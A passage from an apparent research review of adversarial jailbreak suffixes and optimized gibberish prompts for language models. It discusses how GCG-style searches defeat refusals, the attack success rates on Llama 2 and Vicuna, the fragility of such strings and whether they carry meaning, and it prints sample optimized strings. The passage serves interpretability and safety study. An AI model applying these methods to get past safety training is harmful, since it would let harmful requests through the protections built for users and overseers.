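The strings can also contain part of the target's meaning in other words, which such a count would miss. One target for Vicuna described an album called *Moskva* as "the second and final studio album" by a Russian pop group. The string includes "Mosk", "Russian", "Studio" and "zweiten finishing". "Zweiten" is German for "second", and "finishing" is close to "final". Vicuna wrote that *Moskva* was the second and final studio album of a Russian band, but it named the wrong band, so the string counts as a failure. The string seems to have conveyed most of the sentence but not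 the band's name. Replacing "zweiten" with the German for "third" would be a good test of this interpretation.

Sometimes the model also used words from the string that weren't in the target. One target for Llama 2 was a headline about a crack in a wall at Manchester Airport. The string contains "Airport building", "crack" and "Wall At Gate", in the same order as in the headline, and also "Liverpool Gazette". The model reproduced the headline and then attributed the story to the Liverpool Gazette. The search hadn't optimized for that attribution, so the model apparently took the name from the string and treated it as the name of a newspaper, much as Bard turned pieces of a suffix into headings.

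### Cues about the source

Cherepanova and Zou also found words in the strings related to the target's source. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "Wikipedia", "ipedia" or "wiki", although none of these appeared in the targets. Strings for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The models were probably trained on both Wikipedia and news sites, so these words would make an encyclopedia sentence or a headline more likely.

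This fits the feature view well, because "Wiki" is a good indicator of what kind of text will follow, even though it isn't an instruction. But people can recognize this pattern once they see it, so it isn't one of the hidden features that would distinguish the feature view from the other two.

Cherepanova and Zou looked for less obvious structure by measuring conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a token when the one before it is known. For the 7B Llama model, it was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for the Babel strings and 12.06 for ordinary prompts. This puts the Babel strings about a fifth of the way from random to ordinary text, but their perplexity was as high as that of random strings.

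Entropy is hard to estimate from so little text. There were at most 800 strings of 20 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, most possible pairs never occur. Some of the difference may also come from which tokens the search tends to select, rather than their order. Still, the result is consistent with the slight preference for normal order that Rakotonirina and colleagues found.

### How easily the strings break

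Cherepanova and Zou then randomly removed, replaced or moved tokens in the successful strings. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the strings, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Moving tokens did slightly less damage, but moving four still broke more than 95%. In one of their examples, Llama no longer treated the string as meaningful after they removed a few tokens.

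This result is compatible with the other study, in which 73.2% of the autoprompts could lose a token. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for any token they could safely remove, while Cherepanova and Zou removed one at random. If about 1.9 tokens in ten are prunable, a random deletion will hit one of them about 19% of the time and change the output the other 81%. This comparison is rough, since the models and string lengths differ.

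Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the strings for the Llama models. But most of these strings contain several punctuation marks, and removing any two tokens already breaks over 90% of them, so this result doesn't show that punctuation matters more than other tokens. It might, perhaps because it marks a type of document or works as a kind of code, but to show this, researchers would have to remove equal numbers of punctuation marks and other tokens.

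The strict definition of success may also exaggerate how fragile the strings are. A string fails if a single word of the sentence changes, whereas a jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful answers. However, most of the replacements that Rakotonirina and colleagues tried changed the continuation a great deal, so most of the failures were not near misses.

### Toxic sentences were no harder to produce

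Since the Llama models had been trained to avoid harmful output, we might expect toxic targets to be the hardest. They were the easiest for all four models:

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Company emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

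Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that alignment training doesn't cover such unusual prompts. The percentages alone don't establish that, because the sets of targets differ in other ways. The search worked best for short targets and for sets of sentences that were predictable to the models, and the toxic sentences were among the more predictable. For strings of random tokens, which are very hard to predict, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

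A comparison with plain instructions strengthens their case. The researchers also prompted the models with "Repeat this sentence", followed by the target, and measured the logarithm of the target's perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. With this instruction, the 7B Llama model's value was 2.5 for toxic sentences and between 1.9 and 2.3 for the other three sets. After the Babel strings, it was 0.48 for toxic sentences and between 0.60 and 1.02 for the others. Toxic sentences were therefore the hardest of the four sets to elicit with a clear request and the easiest with gibberish. The larger Llama model showed the same reversal.

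Training can make optimized strings less effective, however. Cherepanova and Zou optimized strings to elicit 60 sentences about Harry Potter from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the books. The success rate was 36%, compared with 66% for the original model. The fine-tuning had made the sentences less predictable to the model. Safety training may instead teach a model when to refuse, without making toxic sentences much less likely once a prompt gets past the refusal.

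### Partial meaning in a fragile form

Both studies found that optimized strings have some meaning for the model. Tokens that name cities, nationalities and types of document affect the output in ways we can understand, which would be a strange coincidence if the strings were arbitrary triggers. But the strings depend on their exact form far more than we would expect of an ordinary instruction. A Babel string usually stops working altogether if we delete a token. With an instruction like "Repeat this sentence", a model should still repeat the sentence if we delete "this", and should repeat the remaining words if we delete one from the sentence itself.

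Gibberish is probably more fragile than clear instructions, but neither study tested this directly. Cherepanova and Zou didn't damage their plain instructions the way they damaged the gibberish, and the ordinary passages in the other study were texts to continue rather than instructions. Those passages also failed when the researchers shuffled them. Some of the difference may reflect how hard it is to get an exact sentence out of a model by any indirect means.

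The search can explain why meaning and fragility go together. A word related to the target is a good candidate because the model already associates the two. The remaining tokens compensate for that word's shortcomings, possibly through accidental effects that disappear when anything changes. The string would then have some meaningful content but still need most of its other tokens to work.

These results are better evidence that strings contain meaning than that they contain instructions. "Critics", "Phoenix" and "wiki" indicate a topic or a type of text, not an action to take. This is expected for Pythia, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, but the best examples from the chat models are also cues of this kind. A suffix like the one containing "reiterate the first sentence" may be different, because it can't rely on the topic of any one request.

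### Suffixes attached to refused requests

The main limitation of both studies is that they didn't ablate suffixes attached to requests that a model would otherwise refuse. Such a suffix only has to change how the model responds, since the request can supply the content. It might therefore need fewer meaningful words, or depend less on its exact form, than a string that has to carry enough information to specify a whole sentence.

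More recent work on refused requests covers parts of this question. *Mask-GCG* (2025) reports that some tokens in adversarial suffixes are redundant and about 83% have a high impact, but these totals don't show whether readable tokens matter more. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov and colleagues cut off the influence of the whole suffix, not of individual tokens.

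*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* tests suffixes token by token, but it uses readable ones that present a harmful request as fiction or satire, because GCG suffixes didn't work on the two models in the study. The researchers added one token at a time and measured how much it suppressed the features linked to refusal. In an example with Gemma 2 2B, most of the suppression came with the word for "fictional". After that word was added, turning down the features that represent harm had much less further effect on the refusal features, so the word seems to affect refusal partly in the same way. On Llama 3.1 8B, the suffixes suppressed the refusal features only about half as much, and the most influential tokens made less sense.

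So a single meaningful word can account for much of a suffix's effect on refusal, at least when the suffix is in plain English. The same measurement on a successful GCG suffix would show whether the refusal signal falls at the readable fragments or at the symbols between them.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents another method that could help identify which tokens matter. It starts with a successful jailbreak and the plain request, which the model refuses. It then copies small parts of the model's internal state from the refused prompt into the jailbreak until the model refuses the jailbreak too. Each part belongs to a specific token and feature. On a Llama model, this took about six changes on average, whereas earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

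The most important changes were at the tokens of the user's message in the earlier layers, and almost all at punctuation and template tokens in later layers. Models may therefore gather information at punctuation marks as they process text, which could be one reason gibberish strings work less well without their punctuation. Kumar and Ahuja studied many kinds of jailbreak, so this pattern is not specific to suffixes. But because their method explains one jailbreak at a time, researchers could apply it to a suffix containing a phrase like "reiterate the first sentence" and see whether any of the decisive changes fall on those words.

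## Whether models recover the meaning of scrambled text

Language models can read some text that most people can't, most clearly text with scrambled spelling. Many readers can follow "The cmopany riased its pcires", where each word keeps its first and last letters, but few could read "het panmoyc esdair sti cripes", the same sentence with all the letters of each word out of order. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested how well models could restore sentences scrambled in the second way. GPT-4 undid about 96% of the scrambling, GPT-3.5 undid 73%, and Falcon-180B, a large open model, undid 13%.

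Mild scrambling does little harm because few English words turn into one another when only their inner letters move, and the context usually shows which word is right. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that the language model BERT learned almost as well from mildly scrambled text as from clean text. Scrambling all of a word's letters loses some information, since "cripes" could be "prices" or "cripes" itself.

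These sentences had a meaning before they were scrambled by a simple rule, whereas an optimized string usually has no original sentence and no rule to undo. To test whether models can read such strings, researchers have used search to produce gibberish with a known meaning.

### Strings that a model can translate back

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, took an ordinary sentence *S* and searched for a string from which models could recover it:

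$$S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here *x* is a candidate string, *M* is a model and *t* is a task such as translating the string into natural language. The search swaps tokens much as GCG does, and it uses two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The researchers call the result, *S′*, an *unnatural* version of the sentence.

The strings that Cherepanova and Zou called "LM Babel" also made models write a given sentence. Unlike Cherepanova and Zou, Duan and colleagues then tested whether models could use the content of their strings for other tasks, such as answering questions. They also began the search with the sentence's own words, shuffled and interspersed with exclamation marks, so many of those words remain in the final strings.

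One of the sentences was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." Its unnatural version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7" and contains fragments of code and what looks like German. It also contains "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers.

Duan and colleagues checked the strings by having them translated back into ordinary language. The translations matched the original sentences word for word 56% of the time in one set and 66% in another. Many of the other translations were close, but the strings are not always equivalent to the sentences they came from.

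### Answering questions about gibberish

The main tests put a plain English question after a passage of gibberish. For the first, SynContextQA, GPT-3.5 generated facts about things that don't exist, such as a packaging initiative by a company called EcoGardens. These facts could not have been in a model's training data, so it had to get the answer from the passage. The second, SimGSM8K, has 100 fairly easy problems from a collection of school mathematics, and the model has to calculate the answers.

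Duan and colleagues compared the unnatural passages with the originals and with the shuffled words and symbols that the search started from. The table gives the average share of correct answers for the two models used in the search and for five others, including GPT-4o.

| Test | Models | Natural | Shuffled with symbols | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynContextQA | Used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
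| SynContextQA | Not used in the search | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| SimGSM8K | Used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| SimGSM8K | Not used in the search | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The comparison with shuffled words is the most informative. The shuffled passages contained every word of the original, yet the five other models did much better with the unnatural passages. The search must have added something these models could use, even though it was never tuned for them.

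The arithmetic results also count against the idea that the strings exploit quirks of Mistral and Vicuna, the two models used in the search. Those two kept only about 42% of their normal accuracy on the unnatural problems, while the other five models kept about 61%. Llama 3 70B, which is much larger than either search model, kept the most, at 75%. Better models seem to do better with the same strings, as we would expect if the task were a kind of reading.

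The ability doesn't depend on chatbot training. Duan and colleagues also tested versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B that had learned only to predict text, giving them eight solved problems in plain English to show the format. These models solved 38% and 42% of the unnatural problems, roughly half as many as they solved in plain English.

It is less clear that the strings are unreadable to people. Duan and colleagues call them incomprehensible to humans but report no test with human readers. The unnatural version of a sentence about a company's share price contains "GoldMine", "stock", "last" and "20%". Anyone asked how much GoldMine's shares rose last week would probably guess correctly.

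The researchers added arithmetic to make guessing harder. If the question about Carly is how many arms there are in total, the answer is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49. Someone with only the words and numbers might pair them differently and get 7 × 14 + 5 = 103. A patient person might still choose the right pairing, since starfish usually have five arms. Giving people the same passages and questions would show whether models do better than people, and by how much.

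### How the models might do it

Duan and colleagues think that models first pick out the keywords and then work out how they fit together. To test the first step, they deleted each token in turn and measured the change in the model's final activation:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert h(x) - h(x \text{ without } x_i) \rVert$$

Here *h* is the last layer's activation at the end of the string, which the model uses to predict the next token. In Llama 3 8B, deleting a token from the original sentence usually caused a bigger change than deleting one that the search had added. This resembles the difference between key tokens and fillers in autoprompts.

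The evidence for the second step is weaker. Duan and colleagues compared the model's activations for a natural passage and its unnatural version as they added the question one token at a time. The activations became more alike, especially when words related to the passage appeared. They conclude that a model doesn't always understand an unnatural string by itself and depends heavily on the question that follows.

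But the same question followed both passages, which could make the activations more alike regardless of what the passages mean. These models process text from left to right, so a question can't change the activations at earlier tokens. The comparison presumably used the last token, where both prompts now ended in the same words. Adding the question to an unrelated passage would show how much of the convergence is due to meaning.

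The translation test is better evidence that models can recover some of the content without help from the question, since an instruction to translate the text gives no hint that it concerns starfish or share prices. But success at translation is also the least surprising result, because the search had optimized the strings for recovering the sentence.

In another experiment, the passage came in one message, the model's reply was fixed as "OK, got it", and the question came in the next message. The five models not used in the search scored 0.86 on SynContextQA and 0.51 on SimGSM8K, close to their earlier results. So the question and the gibberish don't have to be in the same message, but the models still saw the question before answering.

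Duan and colleagues also converted activations from the middle of the network into words. Without its noise, the unnatural version of "Ruiz receives a monthly salary of $500" reads "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives". The converted activations mostly follow this scrambled order but end with "receives a salary", which may be a sign that the model reorders the words. A few such examples can't show how often this happens.

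To test whether keywords alone were enough, the researchers cut the original problems down to their most influential tokens. Even with 70% of the tokens left, four models solved 12% to 25% of the problems, compared with 41% to 75% for the unnatural versions. This suggests that the unnatural versions contain more than keywords. However, the shortened problem about Carly had lost the number 14, which is needed to solve it, while the unnatural version kept all the numbers.

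The shuffled passages are a fairer baseline because they kept all the words. It is still unclear why the unnatural versions did better. For example, the search may have placed related words closer together or added tokens that serve the same function as grammar.

The search's results depend on the original words. When Duan and colleagues started without those words and barred the search from using them, performance was much worse, though they give no figures. The strings are therefore closer to badly damaged English than to a language unique to models. Models can also use damaged text in other settings. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), researchers deleted parts of ordinary example prompts until they were incoherent, and what remained worked about as well as prompts from established optimization methods.

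### Training on unreadable instructions

If unnatural strings contain the same information as ordinary instructions, a model should be able to learn from them. Duan and colleagues tested this with LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. GPT-4 first shortened the instructions, because the search couldn't handle long ones. The researchers then trained one copy of each base model on the shortened instructions and another on unnatural versions of them, leaving the answers in plain English.

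GPT-4o judged the two copies' responses to ordinary requests. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The copies trained on unnatural instructions won 49.78% of the comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 47.13% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.22% for Llama 3 70B.

A model can also learn a good deal from the answers alone, such as how long and how polite they should be. The researchers therefore trained further copies with random tokens in place of the instructions, or with no instructions at all. These did far worse in the judge's comparisons. On a separate collection of tests with known answers, the results were more mixed:

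| Base model | Type of question | Natural | Random | Empty | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Multiple choice | 54.5% | 56.3% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Free answer | 58.3% | 44.5% | 46.7% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Multiple choice | 60.7% | 58.5% | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Free answer | 61.6% | 48.1% | 59.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Multiple choice | 72.1% | 63.5% | 61.1% | 70.7% |
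| Llama 3 70B | Free answer | 80.9% | 63.1% | 66.2% | 79.9% |

Llama 3 8B did better on multiple-choice questions with either random or empty instructions than with unnatural or natural ones, so those questions are a poor measure of what it learned from the instructions. Gemma scored only about a point lower on free answers without instructions than with unnatural ones. The strongest evidence comes from the largest model, where unnatural instructions beat both controls by a wide margin.

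The paper's title refers to Ilyas and colleagues' work on images, but this experiment is less demanding than theirs. They trained a classifier on pictures whose visible content pointed to the wrong label, so it could learn to recognize real cats only from alterations that people don't notice. In the LIMA experiment, the instructions still contain many readable words that point to the right answer, so a model could learn from those words and ignore the rest.

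Training on shuffled instructions would have been a useful control. If it worked equally well, the surviving words would explain the result. A closer copy of the image experiment would use strings whose readable words suggest one request, such as a recipe, but which models translate as another, such as a poem. Researchers would pair each string with an answer to the translated request. If a model trained on these pairs learned to follow ordinary requests, it must have picked up something that people reading the visible words would miss.

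Duan and colleagues also looked for patterns in the gibberish itself. They trained models on different versions of school mathematics problems and tested them on unnatural ones. Models trained on unnatural versions got 31.8% right, compared with 20.6% for those trained on natural versions. Training on such strings evidently helps, so models don't otherwise read them as well as they could. The result also suggests that strings from the same search have regularities that a model can learn, though these could be as simple as which kinds of token to ignore.

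### Evil twins

An unnatural string from this search has to let a model recover the original words. Melamed and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on "evil twins", made a different demand: the gibberish had to lead to the same answers as an ordinary prompt. They measured the difference between an original prompt *p*\* and a substitute *p* with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

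$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(a \mid p^*) - \log P(a \mid p)\right]$$

The divergence measures how much less likely the model's answers to the original prompt become, on average over many answers, when the substitute replaces that prompt. It is zero if the substitute leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. In practice, the researchers collected 100 answers from Vicuna-7B for each original prompt and used GCG to find a string that made those answers as likely as possible.

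For "Name two ways to aerate soil", they got "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7, which means that a typical answer is about 40 times less likely after the gibberish than after the original. That factor applies to the whole answer, so if the answer were 100 tokens long, each token would be only about 4% less likely on average.

GPT-4 also generated a candidate prompt from the answers, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which has a divergence of 19.4, or about 18% per token for an answer of that length. A person would judge this question much closer to the original than the gibberish, but it leaves out the request for two ways, whereas the gibberish includes "két", Hungarian for "two", right before "ways". A more exact English version might have had a lower divergence than either, so the comparison doesn't show that gibberish generally preserves meaning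 better than clear English.

Starting from meaningful words helped here too. The search produced a string closer to the original prompt than GPT-4's suggestion was for 92 of 100 prompts when it began with that suggestion, but for only 54 when it began with arbitrary tokens. Adding a preference for fluent text made the strings easier to read but less faithful to the original prompts.

GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers to 100 of the strings, which is a more direct check on what Vicuna did with them. It rated 71 as answering the original prompt faithfully and another 22 as doing so to some extent.

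Melamed and colleagues expected that a few related words would account for each twin's effect and that most of the rest would be expendable. To test this, they replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown token. Replacing tokens generally changed the model's behavior more in the twins than in the original prompts, and in several models very few tokens were expendable.

This complicates the idea that models filter out the noise, because a reader who understands a sentence by ignoring its damaged parts should not be affected by changes to those parts. Tokens from the original sentence may matter most while the others still matter, which would fit both studies.

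The effect of word order depended on the model. Shuffling hurt the twins less than the original prompts in the Pythia and Gemma models and in Phi-2, but somewhat more in Mistral. There was no clear difference in Vicuna. If models always read gibberish as a bag of keywords, the twins should have been less sensitive to order than the original prompts in every model.

### Different activity inside the model

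A model could get the right answer from gibberish without processing it like ordinary language. *Unnatural language processing* examined this in two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, with prompts for recalling facts. To ask which continent a place is on, a person might write "belongs to the continent of" after its name. Optimizing the prompt by search produced "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which worked better. On average, the larger model answered correctly 46.1% of the time with optimized prompts, compared with 28.8% with prompts written by people.

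The researchers then recorded which units each prompt activated in the parts of the network thought to store facts. On a scale from 0 to 100, prompts of the same kind had an overlap of 33 to 66, while prompts of different kinds had an overlap of only 13 to 26. (The kinds included a third type of prompt, made of numerical vectors that correspond to no token.)

They also looked for the words that most strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. In the smaller model, these included "why", "does" and "really" for human prompts, and programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename" for optimized prompts. The researchers suggest that only natural prompts activate a truly linguistic circuit. In the larger model, however, the units for optimized prompts responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between the two kinds of prompt tended to be higher.

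This profile of the optimized prompts is based on only four units in each model, although looser criteria that included more units gave similar results. More importantly, different words will activate different units even if they mean the same thing. A prompt in French would probably look different from its English translation on this measure, but that wouldn't mean the model had failed to understand the French. Comparing the overlap between gibberish and English with the overlap between two languages would better show how unusual the gibberish is.

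The models' ability to use these prompts comes from training, even though the training text contained nothing like them. When the researchers ran the same search on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, the resulting prompts almost never produced a correct answer.

Melamed and colleagues (2025) tracked the internal predictions of 17 open models from layer to layer. In the models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a natural prompt and its scrambled twin started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. The agreement at the end is expected, because the search for twins required the outputs to match. The gap in the middle could mean that the model represents the two prompts differently, but it may be partly an artifact, because the researchers turned the middle layers' activations into predictions with the network's final step, which is designed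 for the last layer.

### Carrying a message and causing an effect

All this shows that an unreadable appearance doesn't prevent a string from carrying a message. Whether jailbreak suffixes carry one is a separate matter, because the searches that produce them reward something else:

| Kind of string | What the search rewards | Where the search starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural version (Duan and colleagues) | Recovering a known sentence | The words of that sentence, shuffled |
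| Evil twin (Melamed and colleagues) | The same answers as a known prompt | Arbitrary tokens or GPT-4's guess at the prompt |
| Jailbreak suffix (Zou and colleagues) | An opening such as "Sure, here is" | Meaningless filler |

We can compare the first two kinds of string with an original, but a jailbreak suffix has none. We also can't infer from its target text which message, if any, would have produced that text, because many different messages can have the same effect.

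*BayesPrompt* illustrates this with 371 quiz questions. The researchers used GCG to search for a prompt that would produce the answer to each one. The resulting strings often made the answer more likely than the real question did. One string for "Sebastian Vettel", a racing driver, contains "accused", "Batman" and, at the end, "driver". It indicates the topic, but not that the original question was about a particular race in 2018.

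The researchers explain the problem with Bayes' rule:

$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$$

To infer the question *q* from the answer *a*, we need to know how likely the answer is after that question, *P*(*a* | *q*), and how likely anyone is to ask it, *P*(*q*). GCG uses only the first. The researchers' own method uses both and finds far more readable prompts, but these are often the wrong questions. For the same answer, it produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". So even a clear English prompt that produces the right answer may not be the original question.

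Readable prompts can also have effects that are hard to explain by their meaning. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable instructions that would improve a model's answers without mentioning the task. A language model proposed instructions about tone, ritual, persona and the like, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the subject. On the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, the best of these prompts averaged 73.2% accuracy across seven tests, compared with 68.0% for prompts that another method had optimized for each task and 60.1% for the best standard prompt. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts did about as well as the best alternative.

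Some of Batorski and colleagues' other prompts made models choose the first option in multiple-choice questions, often more reliably than a direct order did. This is less puzzling, because those prompts had themes of being first, which a model could take as a hint. But the gains in accuracy are hard to explain as a response to relevant advice, since the filter was meant to exclude it.

A suffix might therefore contain a phrase that the model understands and still work for some other reason. To check, researchers would have to change the relevant words and see whether the answer changed, even if a model could translate the suffix without knowing its target and the translation fitted that target.

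## Whether jailbreak suffixes also shape answers to harmless requests

When a suffix gets a model to answer a harmful request, it's hard to tell whether the suffix conveyed content or only stopped the model from refusing, because the model answers either way. Harmless requests make the difference easier to see. No chat model refuses to name the capital of France, so a suffix that only prevents refusal should leave the answer mostly unchanged. If the suffix also carries content, some of it should show up in the answer.

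Testing a suffix on harmless requests can miss meaning that the suffix carries. A suffix that meant "do not refuse" would hardly change the answer to a harmless question. A suffix could also change an answer without carrying any meaning, just by disrupting the model's processing. The most informative result would be a specific change that recurs across unrelated requests.

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes to test whether suffixes are features. (Wei Zhao's group is not the one that separated harmfulness from refusal.) Most of the experiments date from 2024, so the models are old.

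### Suffixes fitted to harmless answers

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues used nothing harmful until the final test. They had Llama 2 answer 1,000 harmless requests in a fixed style, once as numbered points and once as verse, and used GPT-4 to filter out anything harmful or badly written. For each style, they searched for a single suffix that would make a model give the styled answers. They used GCG's loss, averaged over the requests, with the styled answers as targets instead of an opening such as "Sure, here is".

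The answers cover many topics, so style is the main thing one suffix can contribute to all of them. Some of the targets are rather silly. In the one about the capital of France, the first point is that it is Paris, and the second is that it is "actually a city, not a country".

Each suffix has two forms. A model first converts every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A *vector suffix* is made directly of such numbers, which need not match any token. For a *token suffix*, the search penalizes numbers that are far from any real token's embedding, then substitutes the nearest tokens. Only a token suffix is text that someone could type into a chatbot, like a GCG suffix.

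The researchers then added the suffixes to 500 other harmless requests and to 520 harmful ones. On Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 judged that the token suffix for numbered points imposed its style on 87.0% of the harmless answers, and the model complied with 67.8% of the harmful requests. The token suffix for verse imposed its style on 88.4% of the harmless answers, but the model complied with none of the harmful requests. Checks by hand gave nearly the same figures for style.

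So a suffix can carry a feature strongly and reliably without weakening refusal at all. The verse suffix is also a control for the other suffix, since the same search on the same requests produced both, and both push the model towards answering. If that push were enough to overcome Llama 2's refusals, the verse suffix should have overcome them too.

The vector suffixes showed the same contrast. On Llama 3 8B, the verse suffix produced verse in 85.4% of answers to harmless requests but drew harmful answers to only 5.4% of harmful requests. For the numbered-points suffix, the corresponding rates were 94.4% and 93.6%. Models with weaker safety training complied with harmful requests with suffixes of either style. Mistral-7B complied with 66.8% of harmful requests with the token suffix for verse, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the suffix, because the paper gives no rate for Mistral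 without one.

### Why numbered points but not verse?

One possible reason is how the answers begin. A numbered answer starts with "1.", so it can't open with "I cannot", while a poem can start with almost any word, including "I". Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of the answer. If this explanation is right, the suffix for numbered points works for much the same reason as one that makes the model begin with "Sure", and the rest of the style may not matter. Researchers could test this by starting Llama 2's answers with "1." without a suffix.

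Numbered points may also be a stronger sign than verse that an answer is coming, because chat models learn from a lot of helpful text written as steps and lists and much less written in verse. The feature view predicts this kind of association.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested only one suffix of each kind per model, so the two suffixes for Llama 2 could differ in ways unrelated to numbering or verse. Testing ten suffixes for each of ten styles would show whether the styles that defeat refusal are the ones that fix the opening word.

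### Suffixes fitted to harmful answers

The second experiment is more relevant to jailbreak suffixes. Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on 1,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which makes it an attack much like GCG. Their best token suffix worked on 77.8% of the test requests on Llama 2, compared with 76.7% for the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes. They then added suffixes from this search to harmless requests and read the answers to look for recurring oddities.

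With one vector suffix, Llama 2 often answered with a program in BASIC, an old programming language. Asked for tips on staying healthy, it wrote a line of code that would print the advice to eat a variety of foods. With another vector suffix, it often repeated itself. GPT-4 found these traits in 54.6% of the answers for one suffix and 54.2% for the other, while human checkers found them in 62.8% and 61.4%. A third vector suffix made the model tell stories or set scenes, but only in 28.6% of its answers. Among token suffixes with a trait, the paper reports a rate for only one, which tended to make the model answer in bullet points. GPT-4 found this trait in 78.6% of cases.

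The table shows GPT-4's judgments for all eight suffixes on Llama 2.

| Trait | Form | Fitted to | Harmless answers with the trait | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Tokens | Harmless answers | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Verse | Vectors | Harmless answers | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| Numbered points | Tokens | Harmless answers | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Numbered points | Vectors | Harmless answers | 98.4% | 99.4% |
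| Bullet points | Tokens | Harmful answers | 78.6% | 77.8% |
| BASIC program | Vectors | Harmful answers | About 54% | About 90% |
| Repetition | Vectors | Harmful answers | About 54% | About 90% |
| Storytelling | Vectors | Harmful answers | 28.6% | 93.5% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that jailbreak suffixes "sometimes" represent meaningful features. They acknowledge that they saw no trait in some suffixes, which may have had none or may have had one they failed to recognize. But they don't report how many suffixes they examined, and four with a trait out of five would be a very different finding from four out of 500.

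None of the four came from GCG either. The 2024 version of the paper, *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*, mentions that GCG suffixes can "occasionally" lead to answers in a particular format, such as numbered points, and gives this as the reason for the experiments. Neither version gives a figure for how often this happens.

### Which traits are good evidence of content?

The bullet points come from the only one of the four suffixes that a person could type, but they are weak evidence. Chat models often use lists anyway, and a list is the natural answer to some of the harmless requests, such as the one for three tips. Unless we know how often Llama 2 used bullet points without a suffix, we can't tell how much of the 78.6% is due to the suffix.

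The style may also have come from the target texts. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the search picked up bullet points because much of the harmful material consists of step-by-step instructions. If so, the style leaked from the targets into the suffix, much as the word "Sure" leaks into many GCG suffixes. When a GCG suffix is fitted only to a short opening, there is much less style to pick up.

The repetition could simply be a sign that the suffix impairs the model's writing. One of the repetitive answers opens by announcing its health tips twice and then advises, "Stay is to drink plenty of water," which reads more like a breakdown in fluency than repetition adopted as a theme. Jailbreaks can also make models worse at tasks unrelated to safety. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that some greatly reduce accuracy on math problems.

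The BASIC programs are much harder to explain away. The normal rate of health advice in BASIC must be close to zero, and a suffix that merely made the model's answers worse would be unlikely to produce one particular programming language in half of them. The model also tends to announce the format. It introduces the health tips as "written in the style of a BASIC program", as a chatbot would if a user had asked for that style.

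But the suffix may convey something vaguer than a request for BASIC, such as a programming exercise with several parts, and leave the model to fill in the details. When the question was about the ethics of data privacy, the model offered a solution in Python. Other answers refer to "each of the tasks" although the user had set only one. The suffix would then be more like a cue about the kind of text, as "wiki" was in the strings that Cherepanova and Zou studied, than an instruction.

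The main problem with the BASIC result is that it comes from a vector suffix. Its numbers can take any value, so it can put the model into states that no typed text would reach, and a string of tokens may not be able to hold the same content. We also couldn't learn what a vector suffix means by looking up the tokens nearest to it. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesized that, near any ordinary prompt, there are vectors that make a model do an unrelated task almost as well as the best vectors for that task. The BASIC suffix is good evidence that a search for harmful answers can pick up unrelated content, but it is only indirect evidence about token strings like the one containing "Now write oppositeley".

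### Comparing the influence of suffix and request

To check that the suffixes were responsible for these answers, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal state in three situations: with the request alone, with the suffix alone and with both together. They used the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt, from which the model computes the first word of its answer. Call these three activations *H*<sub>r</sub>, *H*<sub>s</sub> and *H*<sub>r+s</sub>. The measure is the ordinary Pearson correlation between two lists of numbers:

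$$\mathrm{corr}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}$$

If *H*<sub>r+s</sub> correlates more strongly with *H*<sub>r</sub>, the request is mostly in control, and if it correlates more strongly with *H*<sub>s</sub>, the suffix is.

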